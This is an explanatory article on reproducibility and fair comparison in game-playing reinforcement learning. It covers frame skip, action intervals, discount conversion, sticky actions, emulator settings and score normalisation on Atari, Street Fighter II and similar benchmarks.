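# Reproducibility and fair comparison in game-playing reinforcement learning: frame rates, action limits, hardware and opponents

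## How a game-playing agent is run and what its score counts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers often test it on games, which have clear rules and a built-in score and need little computing power to run. The best-known agents play Atari console games, chess, Go, and the strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2, and papers rank them by the points they score or the opponents they beat. These rankings depend on choices that papers often don't report. One agent may have acted four times as often as another, trained for far longer, or played a game that paused while it computed its next move.

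### A game of Pong, step by step

Pong, an electronic version of table tennis, is a simple example. According to *Pong*, a documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the research version of the game, the agent controls the right paddle and a program inside the game controls the left one. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball gets past its own. A full game goes to 21 points.

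At each step of a loop, the game sends the agent an observation, by default a colour image of the screen, 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The agent then chooses an action. Pong has six actions: do nothing, press the fire button, turn the controller right or left, or turn it either way while firing. The game advances and returns the next observation and a reward, which in Pong is 1, −1 or, most of the time, 0. A single image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so most agents take several recent screens as input.

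One run of this loop, from the reset to the end of the game, is an episode. The agent's score is the plain sum of the rewards in an episode, so in Pong it lies between −21 and 21. A high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent played well. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that in some games an agent can accumulate points by repeatedly collecting a series of small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal.

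The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each situation. To improve the policy, many agents estimate a value function: how much reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s* and following the policy from then on. In the notation of Machado and colleagues, with R for the rewards that follow,

q(s, a) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

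The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point earned 100 decisions from now counts for about 0.37 of a point earned now. The discount applies per decision, not per second, so if two agents share the same γ, the one that decides more often looks less far ahead in game time. Researchers usually train agents to maximise the discounted sum of rewards but grade them on the undiscounted sum, because agents trained with a discount tend to score better.

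Pong has a built-in opponent that never changes. Chess and Go have none, so developers often train agents for such games by self-play, in which the agent plays against current or earlier copies of itself. The opposition then improves along with the agent, but wins against its own copies are little evidence of how strong the agent is against other opponents.

### Emulators, engines and the Arcade Learning Environment

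The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977 with 128 bytes of working memory. Its games still run today on emulators, programs that imitate an old machine's hardware closely enough to run the original game code. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a research platform, usually called ALE, built on an open-source emulator named Stella. ALE adds a layer that reads each game's score and detects when the game has ended. An agent can therefore play dozens of very different games through the same interface, receiving the screen and choosing one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, each with or without the button). The games were attractive partly because outside companies had designed them for human players, which kept the researchers' own preferences out of the test.

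Modern games such as StarCraft II need no emulator. The agent connects to the game engine, the software that computes the rules, movement and graphics. In chess, "engine" means the program that plays.

An emulator does not have to run in real time. Bellemare and colleagues report that theirs produced 60 frames a second in real time and up to 6,000 at full speed. An emulator can also pause while the agent chooses an action. In their planning experiments, the agent tried out possible futures in the emulator before each move. Choosing an action took around 15 seconds, and each action covered a twelfth of a second of play, so the agent played about 180 times slower than a person would. On the game Asterix, the better of their two search methods scored 290,700 points, against 987 for the best learning agent. Part of that gap comes from the search method's access to a perfect copy of the game,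 which the learning agents lacked, but a search that long also required the game to pause while it ran.

The emulator is also deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same result. Researchers usually add randomness to stop agents from memorising a winning sequence. The most common method is sticky actions, a setting that sometimes repeats the previous action instead of using the new one.

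### Game frames and decisions

A game frame is one step of the game's clock, which lasts a sixtieth of a second on the Atari 2600. A decision is one choice of action by the agent. Most agents use a frame skip, which holds each chosen action for a fixed number of frames before the agent chooses again. This makes learning easier and speeds up the computation. Machado and colleagues found skips of four and five in common use. The original ALE experiments used five, which gives 12 decisions a second.

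A reported number of "frames" is ambiguous unless the paper specifies which kind it means. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) discuss this problem in an appendix to *Go-Explore*, which presents an algorithm for games in which rewards are rare. They ran the algorithm for hundreds of millions of frames. They call the frames that the emulator produces "game frames" and the ones that the agent sees and acts on "training frames". With a frame skip of four, there are four times as many game frames as training frames, and they note that it can be hard to tell which of the two a published figure refers to. They report all their totals in game frames and always specify which kind of frame they mean.

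The conversions need only the frame skip and the frame rate:

decisions = game frames ÷ frame skip

action interval = frame skip ÷ frame rate

At 60 frames a second with a frame skip of 4, the agent chooses an action every 4/60 of a second (about 67 milliseconds), or 15 times a second.

| Amount of play | Game frames | Decisions at frame skip 4 | Game time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | 4 | 1 | 0.067 seconds |
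| One second | 60 | 15 | 1 second |
| Atari 100k benchmark | 400,000 | 100,000 | 1.85 hours |
| Standard long training run | 200,000,000 | 50,000,000 | 38.6 days |

Training for 200 million frames became customary because DeepMind trained its Deep Q-Network (DQN), the first agent to reach human level on a large share of Atari games, for that long. Atari 100k, a test of how quickly agents learn from little play, is named for its 100,000 decisions, which cover 400,000 frames. The longer budget is therefore 500 times the shorter one. Dividing 200 million by 100,000 gives 2,000 because it compares frames with decisions.

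Recent papers still mix the units. *NASDAQ* (2026) gives the small budget as 100,000 time steps and notes that this means 400,000 in the original environment. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) gives it as 400,000 frames, or roughly two hours. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) gives both counts and the playing time, but then reports training times up to "400k environment steps", using "step" for a game frame, whereas *NASDAQ* uses it for a decision. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, ALE now registers games under two naming schemes, with frame skips of 1 and 4, so one call to the step function advances the game by one frame under the first and by four under the second.

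The convention has spread beyond Atari. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark built on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, also uses a frame skip of 4, so each timestep lasts about a fifteenth of a second.

Even the frame rate can vary between papers. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 20 Atari games. It puts ALE's speed at 30 frames a second and holds each action for three frames, which yields ten actions a second. The original ALE description gives 60 frames a second, at which three frames last a twentieth of a second. At that speed, the models would act 20 times per second of game time, and a 30-second test would cover 15 seconds of the original game. Queries to the model must also be counted separately from actions, because one query can return up to ten actions in a row. An agent that answers 30 queries may have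 acted anywhere from 30 to 300 times.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Raw points mean little across games. A good score in Pong is 21, while in Asterix it runs into the thousands. The usual remedy is the human-normalised score, which places random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, state the version that DeepMind used for DQN:

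human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling* lists reference scores of 29 for random play and 303 for a human on the game James Bond, so an agent that scores 440 has a human-normalized score of 100 × (440 − 29) ÷ (303 − 29) = 150%. DQN exceeded 75% on more than half of the 49 games it was tested on.

The human-normalized score depends heavily on whose play is used as the human reference, and DeepMind used a professional games tester. The formula gives meaningless results when the human does no better than random play. In the first ALE experiments, the human player was a beginner who averaged −2 on Boxing, against −1 for random play. With those values, the agent that scored 44 points would have a normalized score of −4,500%.

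Games with two sides call for a different measure, and the most common is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess player Arpad Elo devised for ranking chess players. Each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A player rated 200 points above the opponent should therefore average about 0.76 points per game. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than predicted and falls if they scored less. The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating of 3,000 in one group of players cannot be compared with a rating of 3,000 in another unless some players have competed in both.

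### Repeating, replicating and comparing

People use the word "reproducible" for several things, and an agent's score can pass one test while failing another.

Repeating a run means starting the same code with the same settings. If the game is deterministic and the researchers fix the seed (the number that starts the program's random number generator), the outcome should in principle be identical, although parallel computation on graphics cards can introduce differences. If they change only the seed, results can vary widely. In *NASDAQ*'s comparisons, an agent called SPR averaged 180 points over five seeds on the game Bank Heist, with a 95% confidence interval from 34 to 432.

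Replicating a finding means writing new code from the published description and checking whether the conclusion still holds. An ambiguous unit in that description can make the replication fail. While exploring, Go-Explore repeats its previous action with 95% probability at each training frame, so a typical action lasts about 20 decisions, or 1.3 seconds of play. A programmer who took "frame" to mean a game frame would build an agent that changes its action about three times a second, and might then conclude that the method does not work.

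Comparing across platforms means comparing scores that different teams obtained with different game settings, software versions or computers. Nobody reruns the experiments, so any mismatch in the set-up affects the comparison. Machado and colleagues give cost as one reason why researchers do it anyway. Even a careful paper such as *NASDAQ* takes its DreamerV3 scores from that agent's original paper. The alternative is to retrain the agents, which is slow. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) retrained several published agents and used the published scores only to check its own reproductions, since the evaluation protocols might differ. Retraining one of those agents, DIAMOND, took 145 to 150 hours per game on a single graphics card, which would come to more than five months for all 26 games of Atari 100k.

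### The settings behind a score

Two scores in the same units are not necessarily comparable, because several settings change what the agent had to do to earn its points. The action interval limits how precisely it can time a move. The game may also either wait while the agent computes or keep running. If it keeps running, the same agent can score differently on a faster machine, and Machado and colleagues list poor reproducibility across hardware as a drawback of such environments. Reaction limits, which set a minimum delay or a maximum number of actions per minute, matter most against people, who cannot click as fast as a program can. The training budget is the amount of play, time or hardware an agent had for learning. One of the simpler methods that Machado and colleagues tested scored about 2,100 on Asterix after 10 million frames and 4,400 after 200 million. The hardware available during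 play matters separately, and it matters a lot in chess and Go, where a faster computer lets a program search more positions before each move. Any win rate or Elo rating also depends on the opponents the agent faced.

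## Choosing how often the agent acts

Most Atari agents choose an action 15 times a second, mainly because DQN did. Castro (2025) notes in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that DeepMind replaced the original frame skip of five with four, which is now the usual setting. But agents score best in some games when they act on nearly every frame, and in others when they hold each action for seconds at a time.

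### What holding an action changes

With a frame skip of 4, the emulator repeats the agent's chosen action for four frames and adds up the rewards. The agent can't react to anything that happens during those frames, which engineers call open-loop control. It then receives the next screen and the total reward, and chooses again.

An agent could plan a different action for each of the four frames, but with 18 joystick actions it would have to choose among 18⁴, or 104,976, sequences. Repeating one action for all four frames keeps the number of choices at 18.

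A longer skip means the agent makes fewer decisions. A two-minute game has 7,200 frames, which makes 1,800 decisions at a skip of 4 and 450 at a skip of 16. This reduces computation and makes credit assignment easier, which is the problem of working out which earlier action earned a later reward. If a shot takes two seconds to reach its target, 30 decisions separate the shot from the reward at a skip of 4, but only seven or eight at a skip of 16. A longer skip also changes exploration. An agent that presses random buttons on every frame mostly jitters around one spot, while one that holds each random button for a quarter of a second travels across the screen.

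A larger frame skip makes control coarser. The agent can stop a paddle only when it makes a decision, and it can't respond to an event that comes just after one decision until the next, which adds to its reaction delay. A larger skip also spaces out the recent screens, usually four, that the agent receives together. At a skip of 4, four screens span 12 frames, or 0.2 seconds. At 16, they span 0.8 seconds. When Castro varied the skip and the number of stacked screens for DQN on five Atari games, both had a large effect on its scores.

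### Converting the discount

Since the discount γ applies per decision, changing the skip changes how far ahead the agent plans. As a rule of thumb, an agent takes account of rewards up to about 1 ÷ (1 − γ) decisions away. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 decisions, which last 6.7 seconds at a skip of 4 and 26.7 seconds at a skip of 16. To keep the discount per second the same, the exponent has to follow the skip:

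new γ = old γ^(new skip ÷ old skip)

Going from a skip of 4 to 16 therefore turns 0.99 into 0.99⁴, or about 0.961.

| Frame skip | Decisions per second | Horizon with γ = 0.99 | γ that matches 0.99 at skip 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1.7 seconds | 0.9975 |
| 4 | 15 | 6.7 seconds | 0.990 |
| 8 | 7.5 | 13.3 seconds | 0.980 |
| 16 | 3.75 | 26.7 seconds | 0.961 |
| 60 | 1 | 100 seconds | 0.860 |

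The conversion is a sensible starting point, but it doesn't always give the best result. Farrahi and Mahmood (2023), in *Reducing the Cost of Cycle-Time Tuning for Real-World Policy Optimization*, tested two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, on a simulated robot arm at action intervals from 4 to 64 milliseconds. With its default settings, PPO learned almost nothing at 4 milliseconds. One likely reason is that it updates after a fixed number of decisions, so a batch that covered 32 seconds of experience at the usual 16 milliseconds covered only 8 seconds at 4. When they scaled the batch size so that every batch covered the same amount of time, performance was nearly the same across the intervals.

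Converting the discount worked less well. At intervals shorter than the starting one, it lowered the scores of both algorithms, partly because the original discount of 0.99 was a poor choice. The best value for SAC at 16 milliseconds was about 0.851 on this task and 0.9987 on another, in which the agent balanced a double pendulum. On a physical robot arm, the researchers tuned the discount to 0.923 at 40 milliseconds and then converted it to 0.786 for 120 milliseconds. The converted value nearly restored the best performance, but the default of 0.99 did not. The conversion is therefore more useful when the original discount suits the task.

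### Why actions look alike at short intervals

Some methods fail when the agent acts very often, even with a converted discount. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) proves why this happens to agents that, like DQN, estimate the value of each action and choose the one with the highest value.

If an action lasts only an instant, nearly all of its value Q(s, a) depends on what comes afterwards, which is almost the same whichever action the agent took. Write V(s) for the value of the situation when the agent follows its policy from the start, and δt for the action interval. The reward during one interval is proportional to δt, and so is the distance that the game moves. If values change smoothly from one situation to the next, then

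Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δt)

where O(δt) is a term that shrinks at least in proportion to the interval. In the limit, every action has the same value and the agent has no basis for choosing.

Real agents have trouble choosing between actions well before the interval between actions shrinks to zero, because their estimates contain errors. Suppose that moving a paddle the wrong way for a fifteenth of a second loses 0.04 points on average. Moving it the wrong way for a sixtieth of a second then loses about 0.01. An agent whose estimates are off by 0.02 can usually tell which direction is better in the first case but not in the second.

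The remedy builds on a proposal that Leemon Baird made in 1994. Instead of Q, the agent learns the rescaled advantage of each action:

A(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) ÷ δt

Dividing by the interval cancels the shrinkage, so the differences between actions keep their size. Tallec and colleagues' version, Deep Advantage Updating, trains one network for V and another for A. It subtracts the best action's output from every output of the A network, so the best action always has an advantage of zero. Without this step, value could shift between the two networks without changing Q.

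The learning rates and the exploration method also had to change. The learning rates must shrink in proportion to the interval. If they shrink faster, the networks never leave their starting point, and if they shrink more slowly, the parameters can grow without limit. DQN explores by occasionally taking a random action, but at very short intervals these random actions average out. Deep Advantage Updating instead uses random noise that drifts slowly, which pushes the agent in one direction for a while.

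Tallec and colleagues compared their method, Deep Advantage Updating, with DDPG, a relative of DQN for continuous controls, on five simulated control tasks with five runs each. They converted the discount for DDPG as well, so short-sightedness cannot explain its failures. Deep Advantage Updating performed reasonably at all the intervals on three tasks, while DDPG got worse or less stable at short intervals on several. The results on the pole-balancing task were too noisy to interpret. On Half-Cheetah, a running robot, the performance of Deep Advantage Updating was not clearly independent of the interval. They suspect that the smoothness assumption fails there because the robot can settle into different ways of moving, such as sliding on its back.

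Atari agents can act at most 60 times a second, so they never reach the continuous-time limit, but the shrinking differences between action values still matter. *Utilizing Skipped Frames in Action Repeats via Pseudo-Actions* (2021) compares repeating actions 1, 4 and 8 times, and repetition helped on every task but one. The paper attributes this to larger gaps between action values and better exploration. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the analysis to agents that predict the whole range of possible rewards rather than the average. The problem is still not fully solved. *A Model-Free Continuous-Time RL Algorithm from Discrete-Time Off-Policy Data with End-to-End Guarantees* (2026) criticises Deep Advantage Updating for making the agent learn two functions that depend on each other. Changing the interval also changes what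 the agent maximises, since a sum over discrete steps only approximates the reward accumulated in continuous time. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a modified definition of the return to reduce that mismatch.

### What the Atari experiments found

Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) ran the first experiment to show how much the skip matters on Atari, in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*. They evolved neural networks on six games for 200 generations, keeping and recombining the better ones, at skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180. They counted only the skipped frames, so a skip of 0 means a new action on every frame.

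Agents did best on Seaquest, a submarine game, when they skipped 180 frames, or three seconds, between decisions. The best skip was 60 frames for Space Invaders and Beam Rider and 20 for Q*Bert. On Space Invaders the evolved agents scored 1,912, against 581 for an early version of DQN. Agents did best with no skipping on Pong and Breakout, where the player must place a paddle precisely, and those that skipped 180 frames never scored a point in Breakout. These scores are the highest that an agent had reached in any single episode so far, averaged over five runs, so a lucky game raises them more than it would raise the usual average.

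Later experiments with DQN-style agents did not reproduce the Seaquest result. Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran (2016), in *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network*, found that DQN scored 5,450 on Seaquest at a skip of 4 and only 1,707 at a skip of 20. Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016), in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600*, trained networks that read the console's memory instead of the screen, and got different answers from a small network and a larger one:

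| Game and network | Skip 4 | Skip 8 | Skip 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, small network | 1,360 | 2,064 | 2,093 |
| Seaquest, larger network | 2,680 | 2,284 | 2,044 |
| Breakout, small network | 100 | 83 | not tested |
| Breakout, larger network | 178 | 103 | not tested |

On Seaquest, a longer frame skip raised the small network's score and lowered the larger one's. These scores come from the best stage of each training run, and Sygnowski and Michalewski saw large swings between stages, so small differences mean little. Still, testing only one network would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The best skip depends on the learning method and the network as well as the game.

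### When skipping helps

In *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) try to explain why skips as high as 180 can work. They define a game's "price of inertia" as the most an agent can lose by repeating an action one extra time before returning to perfect play. This price is small when mistakes are easy to undo and large when one extra step sends the agent over a cliff.

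Their main result bounds the gap between a learned policy and perfect play by the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the price of inertia and grows with the skip *d*. The second comes from errors in the learned values and is proportional to

γ^d ÷ (1 − γ^d)

where γ is now the discount per frame. For γ = 0.99 this factor is 99 with no skipping, about 24 at a skip of 4 and under 6 at a skip of 16. Errors build up over fewer decisions, so they do less damage. A longer skip should therefore help when the game is forgiving and the agent's estimates are poor, and hurt when the game is unforgiving or the estimates are already good. This fits the Atari results fairly well: Breakout punishes a paddle that overshoots, and on Seaquest it was the smaller network that gained from skipping.

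Their experiments followed the same pattern. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, a skip of 3 worked best, even though they had tuned the other settings for no skipping. They also tried lowering the discount, which shortens the horizon too. It helped, but less than a skip of 5, and the best combination was a skip of 3 with a slightly lowered discount. In a soccer simulation, a defender that decided at every step learned to play only a little better than random. With a skip of 32, it outperformed a defender from a team that had won RoboCup, the robot soccer championship.

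### Letting the agent choose the duration

If the best skip varies from moment to moment, the agent could learn when to act quickly and when to wait. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave DQN two versions of each action, one lasting 4 frames and one lasting 20. This agent scored 10,458 on Seaquest, about twice DQN's score at a skip of 4, and also did better on Space Invaders and Alien. It chose the long version about 70% of the time on Seaquest. However, they measured training in decisions, so an agent that chose the long version that often throughout training would have seen almost four times as many game frames as DQN.

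Listing every combination of action and duration becomes unwieldy as the number of durations grows. In *Learning to Repeat*, Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran (2017) instead gave the network separate outputs for actions and durations, so 18 actions and 7 durations need 25 outputs rather than 126. They reported better scores across 31 Atari games than the same algorithm achieved with a fixed skip. But in the soccer simulation, Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues found that a variant of this method did clearly worse than a fixed skip of 32.

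Agents that choose how long to hold each action need to discount rewards by elapsed time rather than by the number of decisions. Otherwise, holding an action longer reduces the discount on later rewards because fewer decisions come before them, which gives the agent a reason to hold actions that has nothing to do with the game. Sharma and colleagues handle this by raising γ to the power of the action's duration.

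Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, gave the agent a small penalty for each decision and let it hold an action for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. It averaged 3.6 decisions a second, against 12 for standard DQN, and scored higher than DQN on 75% of 46 Atari games. In Pong, its decision rate typically rose as the ball approached its paddle and fell after hitting it. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, which is 200 million frames for DQN but roughly 670 million for an agent that decides 3.6 times a second. Orenstein and colleagues doubt that the extra play explains the gain, because the games where their agent decided least often were not the ones where it improved most. Training both agents for the same number of frames would test this more directly.

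### One decision a second in Street Fighter II

Fighting games seem to need quick reactions. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) tested this in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, using Street Fighter II, which runs at 60 frames a second. They used PPO to train agents to play Ryu against the game's computer-controlled Ryu at difficulty levels from 1 to 8. Each agent saw 12 recent frames spaced 8 frames apart and chose among 48 combinations of movement and attack, plus a list of special moves, each launched with a single action. Training ran for 10 million steps with a discount factor of 0.94.

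Some agents had a fixed skip, some drew a random duration for each action, and others learned which duration to choose. Most of the agents that learned durations had separate outputs for action and duration, and one had one output for each combination. After training, each agent played 100 games against the opponent it had trained against. Most also played 20 games against each of 11 characters they had not faced in training. The last column of the table shows the average of those 11 win rates.

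| Duration of each action, in frames | Win rate against Ryu | Average against 11 unseen characters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 4 | 74% | 14% |
| Fixed, 8 | 89% | 11% |
| Fixed, 16 | 100% | 7% |
| Fixed, 60 | 100% | 10% |
| Random, 4 to 8 | 79% | 7% |
| Random, 4 to 16 | 80% | 33% |
| Learned, 4 to 8 | 77% | 22% |
| Learned, 4 to 16 | 83% | 25% |
| Learned, 4 to 16 or 32 | 100% | 22% |
| Learned, 4 to 8, single output | 69% | not tested |

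The agent that decided once a second won every game against Ryu. Agents that learned their own action durations did no better than those with a good fixed frame skip, and against Ryu they did about as well as agents that picked durations at random from the same range. The 95% confidence intervals extend about 8 percentage points either side of the results near 75% and under 3 points from the perfect scores. These intervals reflect only the number of test games, so results from a second training run could differ by more.

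One decision a second is enough because the computer-controlled Ryu follows a script and never adapts, so a move that beats the script once will probably keep beating it. Nguyen and colleagues found that one of the agents that learned its durations repeated the same few actions and kept choosing long durations, regardless of how much health it had left or how close the opponent was. A long skip makes it easier to find a move that beats the script, because each action the agent tries lasts longer and it has fewer decisions to credit for a win. The same policy would probably fail against a person, who would soon learn to block the move.

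The fixed discount may have helped the slow agents too. If a win comes 20 seconds after the move that set it up, an agent at a skip of 60 discounts it over 20 decisions, which leaves about 0.29 of its value (0.94²⁰). At a skip of 4 the delay is 300 decisions, and the win keeps less than a hundred-millionth of its value. The agents also earn rewards for each hit, so they do not rely only on the final win, but the comparison still mixes the effect of the skip with that of a longer horizon. Nguyen and colleagues also do not say whether the 10 million steps are decisions or game frames. If they are decisions, the agent at a skip of 60 trained on 15 times as much play as the one at a skip of 4.

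The results against unseen characters support the view that the agents had learned tricks rather than how to fight. The agent with a fixed skip of 16 lost every game against 7 of the 11 characters. After 2 million more training steps against a single new opponent, an agent that had learned durations of 4 to 16 frames won every game against Guile, Chun-Li and Blanka, but only 5% against Ken and Sagat. Yet an agent trained from scratch for 10 million steps could win every game against any one of the characters, so each script seems to have its own weakness. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using agents with very long skips as a quick test of whether an opponent is exploitable.

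### Choosing and reporting an interval

The Street Fighter II results also show how a comparison can mislead. If Nguyen and colleagues had tested their best learned durations only against the usual skip of 4, they could have reported an improvement from 74% to 100%. But a fixed skip of 16 also reached 100%, so learning the durations added nothing there. A new method therefore needs to be compared with baselines at their own best skip, not just at the default.

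A fair comparison needs a sweep of frame skips for every method, with the same skips and the same number of runs for each. For a game at 60 frames a second, skips of 2, 4, 8 and 16 are a reasonable start, plus one extreme value such as 60 to reveal opponents that can be beaten by repeating one trick. With five seeds, two methods and those five skips, a sweep takes 50 training runs per game. Researchers who cannot run that many on every game can choose the skip on a few games and report results on the others. Researchers should also rerun the winning setting with fresh seeds, as Farrahi and Mahmood did, since the best of many noisy results tends to be partly luck.

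Each frame skip needs a suitable discount factor. The converted value is the natural first choice, but the sweep should include at least one alternative, because the conversion often fell short for Farrahi and Mahmood. Batch sizes and the spacing of stacked screens also depend on the skip. Researchers also need to choose whether to train agents for equal numbers of decisions or equal numbers of game frames, because the two favour different agents.

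If a benchmark fixes the skip, every agent should use it, and the sweep becomes a separate experiment that tests whether the ranking depends on the skip. If the benchmark doesn't fix the skip, a paper should report the frame rate, the skip and the action interval in milliseconds, after checking that the emulator and the surrounding code do not both apply a skip. It should also give the discount per decision and the amount of training in both frames and decisions. If the agent learns how long its actions last, the paper should list the available durations and how often the agent chose each one. Castro recommends analysing results game by game, which is especially useful here because an average over Seaquest and Breakout could hide that the two games need opposite settings.

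## Configuring the emulator and counting the frames

Two Atari agents with the same frame skip can still play under different conditions, because the emulator and the code around it also determine how a game starts, whether every command takes effect, which actions the agent can take and when an episode ends. Machado and colleagues found that papers handled these settings in many ways and often ignored the differences when comparing scores, so they proposed a standard protocol. They argued for some of its values, such as a 25% probability for sticky actions, but others, such as a frame skip of five, are just what they used in their own benchmark runs.

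### How an agent can score by memorising

Because ALE is deterministic and always starts a game in the same state, an agent can find a good sequence of joystick commands and repeat it without using the screen image.

Several of Machado's co-authors built an algorithm called the Brute to do that. It stores every sequence of actions and screens it has seen as a branching tree. Because nothing in the game is random, trying an action once at any point in the tree is enough to learn what it leads to. The Brute follows the best path it has found so far and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier test, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

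Machado and colleagues then trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, once on the deterministic emulator and once with sticky actions:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
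| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On the deterministic emulator, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost most of its score on every game, while DQN's scores barely changed. A high score on a deterministic emulator is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to react to what it sees.

### Random starts

DeepMind's remedy for DQN was to start each test game with a random number of no-ops, actions that do nothing. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library for running games and other environments, still offers this in its standard Atari wrapper, a layer of code between the emulator and the agent. According to *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, the wrapper waits for 1 to 30 frames by default, which is at most half a second.

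After a no-op start, the game is as deterministic as before, so the agent faces at most 30 fixed games instead of one and can memorise a sequence of actions for each. In Freeway, waiting has no effect. Machado and colleagues judged no-op starts insufficient for these reasons.

Other researchers started each game from a random point in a recording of human play. This makes the starting situations more varied, but it also changes what a score means, because an agent that takes over late in a Pong match can no longer reach 21 points.

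### Sticky actions, frame by frame

With sticky actions, the randomness lasts for the whole game. At every frame, the emulator executes

- the agent's chosen action, with probability 1 − ς
- the action it executed on the previous frame, with probability ς

Machado and colleagues recommend ς = 0.25, for training as well as testing. Suppose that an agent with a frame skip of 4 has been moving its Pong paddle left and chooses right from frame 5 onwards:

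| Frame | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's choice | left | right | right | right | right |
| Random draw | new | repeat | repeat | new | repeat |
| Executed action | left | left | left | right | right |

The paddle turns two frames late. The repeat at frame 8 changes nothing, because by then the previous action is also "right". There is no delay 75% of the time, a delay of exactly two frames about 5% of the time (0.25² × 0.75), and the old action lasts through all four frames 0.4% of the time.

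An agent that watches the screen can correct for a paddle that turns a thirtieth of a second late, but one that replays a memorised list of actions cannot, so the small delays add up. A plan with 20 changes of action runs exactly on time in only 0.3% of attempts (0.75²⁰), so the Brute almost never returns to a situation it has already explored.

Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would also break memorisation, but it can ruin good play. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and can lose a life with one wrong jump. Sticky actions only repeat actions the agent chose. The agent can also cancel a jump by switching to "do nothing" shortly before landing, since the old action is unlikely to continue for more than a frame or two. With a fixed random delay, the old action would continue until the delay ended.

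Sticky actions still lower some agents' scores. Sarsa, a simpler learning method that Machado and colleagues tested alongside DQN, scored about a fifth less on Asterix and Space Invaders. Both methods did worse on Breakout, Gopher and Pong than in earlier published results. Scores with and without sticky actions are therefore not directly comparable.

The Sonic benchmark in *Gotta Learn Fast* uses a milder rule called sticky frame skip. Each action the agent chooses has a 25% chance of starting one frame late, in which case the previous action continues for that frame. The delay never exceeds one frame, so in the Pong example the paddle would have turned at frame 6 at the latest. A wrapper that applied the 25% chance once per decision would hold the old action for four frames at a time, and the average delay would be four times as long as under the ALE rule.

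Some scripts still score well under noise this mild. *Gotta Learn Fast* includes a program called JERK that ignores the screen and replays its most rewarding action sequences, keeping an average reward for each because the noise makes outcomes vary. JERK averaged 1,904 points on the test levels, while PPO, which learned from the screen, averaged 1,489 when trained from scratch on each level. A script like this is a baseline that takes little compute, and an agent that can't beat it may be making little use of the screen.

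### Skipping frames without losing objects

Skipping frames can also make objects invisible. Some Atari games draw an object only on every other frame to save hardware resources. The image on old televisions faded slowly enough to hide the flicker, but an agent that looks at every fourth frame may see only the frames where the object is missing. With a skip of five, the object would appear in one observation and be missing from the next.

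DQN solves this by max-pooling, which takes the brighter value of each pixel from the last two frames before a decision. One frame is odd and the other even, so the combined image contains both sets of objects. Sarsa averaged the colours of the two frames instead, and Machado and colleagues found that this improved its scores significantly in most games. They used a frame skip of 5 for both methods.

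They also recommend measuring training by the number of frames the emulator produces, including skipped ones. The agent should finish the episode in which it passes the frame limit, since stopping in the middle would leave an incomplete score.

### Lives, actions and the length of an episode

Many Atari games give the player several lives. For DQN, DeepMind ended each training episode when the agent lost a life, but let test episodes run until the game was over. This trains the agent to expect no more reward after losing a life, which should teach it to stay alive. Later work found that it can also hurt performance. Machado and colleagues recommend ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because a signal about lives gives the agent game-specific information.

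Ending an episode at each lost life can cause two further problems. The training log records points per life rather than per game, so the average is far too low in a game with five lives. In the Farama Foundation's wrapper, where this option is off by default, the reset after a lost life restarts the whole game, so the agent trains only on first lives and may never see the later levels that a full test game can reach.

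Machado and colleagues gave every agent the full set of 18 joystick actions without telling it which ones had any effect. By default, the current environments remove the actions that do nothing in a given game, so the agent has fewer to explore.

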